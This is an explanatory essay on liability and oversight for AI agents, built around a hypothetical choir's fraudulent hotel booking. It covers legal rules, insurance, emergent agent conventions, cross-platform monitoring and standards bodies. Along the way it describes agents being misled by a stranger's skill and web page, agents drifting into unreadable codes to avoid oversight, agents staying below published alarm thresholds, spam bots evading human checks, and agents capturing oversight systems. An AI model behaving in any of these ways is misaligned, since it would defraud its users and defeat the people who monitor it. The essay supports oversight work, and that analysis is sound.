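American law may matter to Marta because the forum's operator and the makers of her agent's software could be American companies. Agency law covers people who act for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. An employer can sometimes escape a deal by showing that an employee had no authority to make it, but that defense is harder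 to make when the deal came from malfunctioning software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract without any person reviewing it. Under these rules, the choir would probably have to pay the hotel's 800 euros.

Some lawyers would prefer to apply the rules for human agents. A court would then ask whether the hotel could reasonably believe that the choir had authorised the cancellation. The answer is probably the same, because the message came from the choir's usual account. It would differ if the hotel had reason to doubt the message, such as a bizarre request sent at 3 a.m.

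In a negligence case, the victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless to skip a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the forum skill had a 4 percent chance of causing this loss of 2,720 euros within a year. Then *P* × *L* is about 109 euros. Reading the web page before the agent did, for five minutes on 200 mornings, would take almost 17 hours, which is worth 250 euros at 15 euros an hour. By Hand's test, Marta was not careless to skip this, but she should have deleted the skill, which would have taken a minute. American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so this reasoning matters most when an agent damages property or injures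 someone.

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The forum's operator could rely on it for the stranger's post, and a skill registry probably could for an uploaded skill. Section 230 does not cover what a platform writes itself, such as the checklist that Moltbook's agents regularly fetch or a registry's own assurance that a skill is safe. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects hosts until they learn of illegal content and fail to remove it promptly.

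Manufacturers are less well protected. Qu and colleagues mention a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims against the developers of an AI chatbot. The ruling did not decide who was at fault.

### Who owes what for the false booking

| Party | What it controlled | Evidence | Legal basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
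| Marta and the choir | Which skills to import, the card, the missing rule | Import report, skill folder, settings | Contract with the hotel |
| Operator of the false booking service | The offer and the money | Bank records, messages | Fraud |
| Author of the skill and web page | The advice the agent read | Session log, web host's records | Fraud, if the author knew the service was false |
| Forum operator | The post and its author's account | Login records, earlier complaints | Weak unless it knew of the fraud |
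| Harness maker | The importer's default settings | Documentation, program version | Contract or negligence, both doubtful for free software and financial loss |
| Model maker | How the model treats strangers' advice | Request logs, if it kept them | Its terms of service, which probably limit claims |
| Bank | The payments | Payment record | Refund rules, if the payments count as unauthorised |

The bank will probably argue that Marta authorised the payments by giving the agent the card. The booking service's operator and the author of the page are the most to blame but the hardest to find. Unless the police trace them, the choir will probably lose the whole 2,720 euros.

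### Making principals or registries pay

One proposal is strict liability for principals, under which whoever runs an agent pays for the harm it does, even if they were not careless. A victim would have to show only what the agent did and who ran it, and would not need replays. Animal law offers a model. Hu and Fangting note that owners are liable for harm their animals do, while nobody is liable for harm done by a feral animal. Principals choose their agents and benefit from them, and strict liability would encourage them to limit what their agents can do.

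The drawback is that a small owner like Marta can't inspect a model or an importer. If she has to pay first and then recover the money from a software company, she will usually give up. Strict liability seems fairer if it is capped at a fixed amount, such as the agent's spending limit, and larger claims depend on fault. A business that runs thousands of agents could reasonably face no cap.

Registries can check skills with less effort than thousands of separate owners. But a registry that had to pay for every malicious skill it missed would block many harmless ones, because even a good sandbox test raises more false alarms than correct ones when malicious skills are rare. Holding registries liable only after a warning is too lenient. Under that rule, Vercel and Microsoft would not have been liable for the false Paperclip skills, which stayed up for three weeks until Zenity Labs reported them.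 A middle option is a duty to scan new and changed skills with reasonable care and to watch the popular ones more closely. This would not have helped Marta, whose skill came from a forum post, not a registry.

### Insurance, bonds and frozen assets

Insurance would compensate victims when the agent's principal has no money. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a loss of 2,000 euros. It expects 100 claims a year, or 200,000 euros. If the losses are independent, it will receive between 80 and 120 claims in most years and can set a steady price. But agents share skills and models, so their losses may not be independent. If one bad skill instead causes losses for 1,000 of the agents once every ten years, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer owes 2 million euros in a single year. Insurers would probably charge more for this risk, limit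 how much they pay per event, or require controls such as a sandbox.

A bond is simpler. The principal deposits money with a marketplace or another third party, and victims can claim from it even if the principal disappears. The size of the deposit limits how much they can recover, and requiring one keeps out people who can't afford it.

Qu and colleagues suggest making it possible to freeze or seize a self-sovereign agent's funds. This could work where the agent holds a digital currency whose issuer can block a wallet. If the agent's copies have separate wallets, though, it would lose only the wallets that investigators find. Freezing also has to happen fast, before the agent moves the money, so the law would need a quick way for an innocent owner to have the freeze lifted.

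### Whether an agent should be a legal person

People can't currently sue an agent, and tracing one to its maker gets harder as it rewrites its strategies and starts copies of itself. Limited legal personality, as Qu and colleagues describe it, would let a court fine an agent, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. It would not give the agent human-like rights. Companies already have legal personality for similar practical reasons.

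The main objection to giving agents legal personality is that it could shield the people behind them. Someone could release an agent with 100 euros in its wallet, collect its profits, and leave its victims to sue the agent for a million. Qu and colleagues therefore want those who materially enable or benefit from a self-sovereign agent to remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. Hu and Fangting worry instead that legal personality would accept ownerless agents when the law should be preventing them.

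Legal personality for agents may also be unnecessary. Maritime law has long let people bring a claim against a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell the ship to pay them, even though nobody thinks the ship has rights. Legislators could allow the same kind of claim against an agent's wallet and keep its makers and operators liable for whatever the wallet doesn't cover.

Criminal law has a gap that an agent's wallet can't fill. Hu and Fangting describe a scenario from the legal scholar Krook in which an agent plans a crime and hires people online to carry out separate, innocent-looking parts. None of them knows the whole plan, and the agent legally can't have criminal intent. Prosecutors would have to show that whoever released the agent intended the crime or recklessly ignored the risk. To do that, they would again need to find that person and have logs of what happened.

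## Overseeing many platforms together

Agents can sometimes cause harm together even though none of them did anything wrong. Investigators usually start with a victim and work back to an agent at fault, but in these cases they won't find one. Suppose a forum post advises agents that book for groups to reserve rooms at three hotels, wait for prices to settle, and cancel two of the bookings. This is sensible advice for any one choir because cancelling is free. Before a singing festival, the agents of 40 choirs follow it, and each reserves 20 rooms at each of three hotels. Together they hold 2,400 rooms but need only 800. The town has 2,500 rooms, so almost every room looks taken. Prices rise, other visitors stay away, and a week before the festival 1,600 rooms become available again.

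Marta's agent was one of the 40, and its log shows a cheap and correct booking. Each hotel has a few group reservations on ordinary terms, and each marketplace has handled only some of the reservations. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, in which an organisation can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they are part of.

Financial markets have already had a failure of this sort. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading programs reacting to one another apparently set off a sudden collapse in American share prices (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies*, 2025). Those programs were far simpler than today's agents.

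### Habits that no single agent has

Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can develop common habits without anyone planning it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 and asked both members of each pair to pick one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

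Ashery and colleagues ran the game up to 40 times with each of four models (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Every group ended up using a single letter, which took about 15 rounds with all but the oldest model. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference at the start. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, indistinguishable from a coin toss, so a test of a single new agent would have found no bias. The bias appeared in the third game. An agent that had played M against Q, switched, and then played Q against M chose M 85 percent of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 percent of the time. M's share rose to 56 percent, each successful match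 reinforced it, and the groups tended to settle on M.

The researchers also planted agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert a group that had already settled on one. Experiments with people suggest that it takes about 25 percent of the group. With the models, it took from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. The groups at the low end had 48 members, so 2 percent was one agent.

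These groups were unusually easy to influence. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, were rewarded for agreeing, and had no reason to care which letter won. On Moltbook, where nothing rewards agents for using the same words, researchers found little sign of local vocabularies. Booking is somewhere in between, because an agent gains from doing what hotels and other agents expect. The models are also old, so the exact thresholds are unreliable.

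### Whether a group can do more than its members

Two switches often control the same light on a staircase. Knowing the position of one switch isn't enough to tell whether the light is on, but knowing the positions of both is. Information theorists call this synergy, and Riedl (2025) looked for it in groups of agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on a task in which each agent named a number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the size of their group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total swung back and forth, so some had to adjust more than others. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented persona, and 200 in which agents with personas were also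 asked to think about what the others might do.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its parts:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I*(*A*; *B*) is how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses' contributions do when added together. After corrections for bias, *S* was typically positive under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5 percent of the groups individually passed the test at the 5 percent level, which is no more than chance would produce. The finding therefore depends on pooling hundreds of groups.

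A different measure separated the three conditions more clearly. Sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents were told to consider what the others might do. These agents also took on the most distinct and lasting roles. Reid and colleagues say that no principal assigned these roles, which is true of the roles in the game, although Riedl had supplied the personas and the instruction. These groups did not solve the puzzle significantly more often than the others.

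Neither synergy nor overlap between agents predicted a group's success alone, but the two together did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that good coordination needs both common aims and different contributions. It also criticizes the common practice of crediting a team's success to the whole being greater than its parts. Riedl used a single task and did not test whether ten agents did better than one. A short instruction changed how a group worked together even though its members exchanged no messages. This is awkward for an overseer, who would have had no messages to monitor.

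Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first arise in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. This could happen because models are good at different things, specialists are often cheaper than one powerful generalist, and common protocols let agents find and delegate work to each other. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the calculations. A dangerous ability that arose this way might go unnoticed, because every agent could pass its own safety test and there would be no new model to announce.

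No experiment supports the argument, and the example is modest, since one capable agent with all four tools could write that report. Tomašev and colleagues also based their argument partly on the limits of individual agents, most of which could then handle only software tasks of under three hours. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so a dangerous ability may well appear in a single model first. The argument from cost still holds. The nearest real case is the attack on Hugging Face, but all the agents involved ran on one company's computers, where somebody could in principle have seen everything.

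### Mapping who influences whom

Tomašev and colleagues propose treating the agents in a market as a network, in which two agents are linked if one messages, pays or supplies the other. Overseers would look for clusters of agents that stay together, interact heavily and suddenly solve harder problems while acquiring more computing power. They would need records of nearly all the traffic between agents and a lasting identity for each agent, even though owners delete and copy agents and agents create their own helpers.

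A marketplace could do this for its own members because their dealings pass through it. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no operator sits between the participants, so nobody has the records or the job of analysing them. Even designs for whole agent economies leave this out. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers among the institutions that govern agents, but acknowledges that its design monitors only single agents and pairs.

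A map of messages would also have missed the festival bookings, because the 40 agents never contacted one another and had only read the same post. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by observing each other's prices. A useful map would therefore have to include what agents read, which is much harder to collect and far more private. Overseers would have to keep some of their alarm thresholds secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a published one.

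### Pooling signals between operators

Operators could instead keep their records private and share only summaries. If every booking site reported how many rooms groups were holding in the town each day, the total of 2,400 would stand out. But the sites would need a way to recognise the same customer across sites, or they couldn't tell 40 choirs with three bookings each from 120 choirs with one.

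The scheme also needs almost every site to join. Suppose the participating sites handle a share *p* of all bookings, and an agent chooses a site independently for each booking. The chance that two of its bookings are both visible is *p*², and the chance that three are all visible is *p*³.

| Share of bookings covered | Both of two bookings visible | All of three bookings visible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
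| 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% |

A voluntary scheme that signs up half the market would therefore have full records of only an eighth of the triple bookings. Its operators could still notice that an unusual number of rooms were on hold, but would struggle to explain why. Hotels that pool booking data could also use it to fix prices, so competition authorities would probably want a neutral body to hold it. According to Reid and colleagues, methods for detecting patterns from partial records are at an early stage, and nobody has settled what kind of institution should run them.

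### Sharing incident reports

Sharing incident reports needs much less infrastructure. A company that catches a harmful skill or a deceptive counterparty describes it in a standard form, and other companies check whether they have encountered it too. This could have shortened the investigation in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to discover that they were investigating two halves of the same attack.

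The main obstacle to incident reporting is that the company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while the benefit goes mostly to others. Reid and colleagues find that organisations routinely keep quiet about incidents they discover internally. They suggest that a marketplace could make reporting a condition of membership. There is no such membership across open platforms, so reporting remains voluntary unless a government requires it.

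Tomašev and colleagues would limit access to such reports to vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems, so that attackers can't use them as a guide. This would shut out Marta, who most needs to hear that a skill in her agent's folder steals passwords. A reporting centre would therefore have to publish a simple warning at once that names the skill and explains what to do about it, and restrict the technical details until most users had removed it.

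### Keeping agents' messages readable

All of these methods work better if people can read what agents write to one another. Reid and colleagues worry about "legibility collapse", in which agents gradually switch to shorthand or codes because these are more efficient, or to avoid oversight. They point to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes reasoning that became harder to read after training for performance. That reasoning is private, but the same pressure could also affect the messages agents send one another.

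AI Village, a shared environment for agents built on leading models, offers a mild example of agents making up their own conventions. The organisation Sage has run it for over a year. When its agents had to interact with agents elsewhere, they set up a public GitHub page with files for other programs to read, and changed the conventions when outside agents had trouble with them. People can still read all of this, but it shows that agents will redesign how they communicate to suit other agents when that helps with a task.

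One safeguard is to require every message between agents to carry a plain-language explanation in a fixed format. The explanation may not match what the message conveys, so an overseer could occasionally give the receiving agent only the explanation and check whether it acts the same way. A company can impose this rule on its own agents, and a marketplace can impose it on its members, but nobody is responsible for it on the open internet.

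### Platforms and standards bodies

Platforms and registries can act fastest. ClawHub scans skills, skills.sh removed the false Paperclip listings within hours of a warning, and Moltbook's hard limits on posting changed agents' behaviour immediately. But none of them can act on another operator's site or see the files of an agent that someone runs at home.

Standards bodies can reach further because many companies build to the same specification. The most important new one is the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a branch of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used open software. It started in December 2025 with three projects: MCP, Block's agent program goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. On 22 October 2026 it took over the Agent Skills format. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format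 by then, people had published a million skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. Anthropic handed over the name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain.

Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the format as individuals, and anyone can contribute without joining the foundation. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, a formal change process, and security guidelines. Until now the specification has had no version number, so developers could not specify which edition a harness followed. A later release might require harnesses to enforce a skill's list of allowed tools, which would improve safety more than any single registry can. This would still not show whether a particular skill is deceptive, and a malicious author could ignore the guidelines.

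Large companies have the most influence over the foundation. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists its founding platinum members, a tier that costs $350,000, as AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026, the foundation announced that it had 146 members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and that a director from AWS chaired its board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A company that sells agents has more reason to want skills that work everywhere than rules that slow down installation or make its harness refuse popular skills.

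Another project from the Linux Foundation (2026), OpenSharing, will standardise how organisations exchange skills, models and data. It should make skills easier to move between companies, which also lets a bad skill reach more places.

### What governments have done

Petrova and colleagues count more than ten institutional steps on agents between November 2024 and August 2026, from payment companies' protocols to the AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST has also consulted on how existing methods of proving identity and permission could apply to agents. If its work produces a widely accepted way to issue credentials, operators could recognise the same agent across platforms, which most of the monitoring proposals require. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, though government purchasing rules and contracts often make them mandatory.

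| Authority | Main step that concerns agents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST's standards initiative and work on identity | Voluntary |
| Singapore | *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) | Guidance for organisations that deploy agents |
| Australia | Gradient Institute's report on multi-agent systems | Identifies gaps and recommends no policy |
| Five Eyes security agencies | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) | Advice to organisations |
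| European Union | AI Act, in phases; Digital Markets Act | The first regulates by use, and the second covers only the largest platforms |
| China | Labelling rules for AI-generated content, since September 2025 | Show that a machine wrote a text, not whose agent it was |

Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to keep people accountable for what it does. Reid and colleagues recommend it as guidance on single agents, along with the advice of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). A company that followed both documents fully could still have an agent among the 40 at the festival.

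Binding rules mostly attach to a product, a use or a large platform. The AI Act would treat each of the 40 booking agents separately and regulate none of them. China's labelling rules would tell a hotel's staff that a machine had written a message, but they probably knew that already. A government could require large platforms to report incidents and share summaries. Because coverage matters so much, requiring this of the few biggest platforms would achieve more than having many small ones do it voluntarily. No government on this list has imposed such a requirement for agents.

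### The case for open platforms

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) make the strongest case for letting agents move freely between platforms. They argue that a service becomes more valuable as more people join, so a market leader benefits from making it hard to leave or to connect from outside. Leaders were also helped by the expense of building connections between services. An agent can now translate one service's data into another's format, and if a service has no interface for programs, the agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the best result rose from 9 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78 percent.

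An agent's owner who can leave a platform has some protection if it raises its prices, changes its rules or sells their data. Small organisations gain most. A choir, for example, can't pay a programmer to connect its calendar to three booking sites. The EU has pursued the same aim through the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones. Marro and Torr think such laws are useful but too slow and narrow to wait for.

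Marro and Torr acknowledge that if agents can use any website a person can, harmful agents can too. They mention AkiraBot, which used an OpenAI model to write spam and got past the tests meant to exclude machines on more than 80,000 websites. Website operators are fighting back, and Cloudflare now sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages. Many services forbid automated access in their terms, and some lose advertising income when agents visit instead of people. Marro and Torr want agents to carry signed permissions that state where they may go and how often, and to pay the same fees as other users. This works for agents whose owners are willing to comply.

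Lock-in can also return through the companies that provide agents. If most people reach shops through two or three companies' agents, those companies can demand payment from the shops or favour their business partners. Open-source harnesses reduce this danger. Marta, for example, could move her agent from OpenClaw to Hermes in a weekend.

### The case for closed platforms

A closed platform can check agents before admitting them, monitor how they interact, and expel those that cheat. It can also map its whole network, require readable messages, and change a bad rule quickly. Every monitoring method that fails on the open internet is feasible inside a closed platform, and people who lose money there know where to complain.

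But the operator decides how to use these powers, and it can exclude a rival's agents in the name of safety or relax its rules for accounts that bring in traffic. Moltbook let one account post far more than its public limit allowed, and outsiders could not find out why. Central control also means that one mistake affects everyone, as when Moltbook left its database open to the internet. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or a sufficiently capable group of agents, could take over a central oversight system and turn it off or use it against others.

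A closed platform also cannot deal with a pattern that extends beyond it. The festival bookings went through several marketplaces, and those on each marketplace would have passed its checks. Closing the platforms solves this only if one company handles nearly all the bookings, which is what supporters of openness most want to avoid. When many small platforms share the market, no owner depends on a single platform, but the records that overseers need are spread across many more of them.

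### Several overlapping authorities

Reid and colleagues describe a middle course they call polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same environment and agents voluntarily follow shared standards. An agent has to connect to services it trusts, find others that use the same standards, and verify that they do. For Marta, a bank could vouch for her identity, a registry for the skills from its catalogue, and a marketplace for her agent's conduct there. If someone malicious took over the marketplace, her credentials would still be valid elsewhere.

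This approach suits the way most institutions have developed, and no government has to design it all at once. Its weakness is that it has authority only over those who accept it. Zhu and colleagues note that we can't assume that members of an open network share any system for identity, permissions, audit or reputation. They propose blockchains as a common record, but add that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is right or its information is true.

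Safer agents may also lose customers. If careful checks add 50 cents to a booking fee of five euros, and customers can't see the benefit, most will choose the unchecked agent. Tomašev and colleagues hope that recognised safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. They also suggest that governments license private auditors and insurers, which would compete to certify agents against public goals. Competing for clients gives auditors some reason to be lenient, so the government would have to check them and withdraw licences from those that are too lenient. Marketplaces could help by refusing uncertified agents above a certain payment, as card companies already do with shops that fail security checks.

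This position seems the most workable of the three because it lets owners leave and still gives somebody the power to expel. But it will not be enough on its own to detect patterns across platforms. That would require the largest platforms to share summaries, even if they didn't want to.

### Separate economies for agents

A more ambitious idea is to design the market in which agents trade so that failures stay inside it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and how easily their effects spread to the human economy. They think that without intervention, an agent economy will emerge by accident, with almost no barrier between it and the human economy.

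A designed agent economy might have its own currency, with controls at the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money. Two assistants that wanted the same holiday flat could bid for it, and the one that gave way could receive credits to spend on something its owner cared about more. If prices inside the economy collapsed, the operator could close the exchange before the losses reached people's bank accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes barriers within the economy. For example, an agent in a market for running code could reach one in a market for private data only through a monitored gateway. This is similar to separating a skill that reads files from one that sends messages, but on a much larger scale.

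Such an economy is useful only if it can affect the real world. If it were sealed, an agent couldn't book Marta a hotel room. But every connection that makes it useful can also let harm out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. People could approve each transaction that crosses the boundary, but agents could easily produce more requests than anyone could read. A single operator can't maintain the barrier alone either, because a company that connects its agents directly to ordinary bank accounts will attract customers from those that don't. Separation also doesn't address differences in agents' abilities. More capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals, so owners who can pay for them may gain steadily at the expense of those who can't.

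Some of the tools would work without a separate economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for the burdens they place on others, such as a fee for filling a shared database with repetitive text, or a tiny tax on each transaction to discourage agents from making huge numbers of them. Suppose the festival hotels charged two euros for each room held and deducted it from the bill of any group that stayed. Marta's agent would pay 120 euros to hold 60 rooms and get 40 euros back, so the two spare bookings would cost the choir 80 euros. The agent would book only one hotel unless waiting for a lower price saved more than that. Nobody would need to identify the 40 choirs, read their agents' messages or discover the forum post.

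All the hotels would have to charge the fee, though. If a few did not, the agents would hold rooms there first, and those hotels would look full long before the others.
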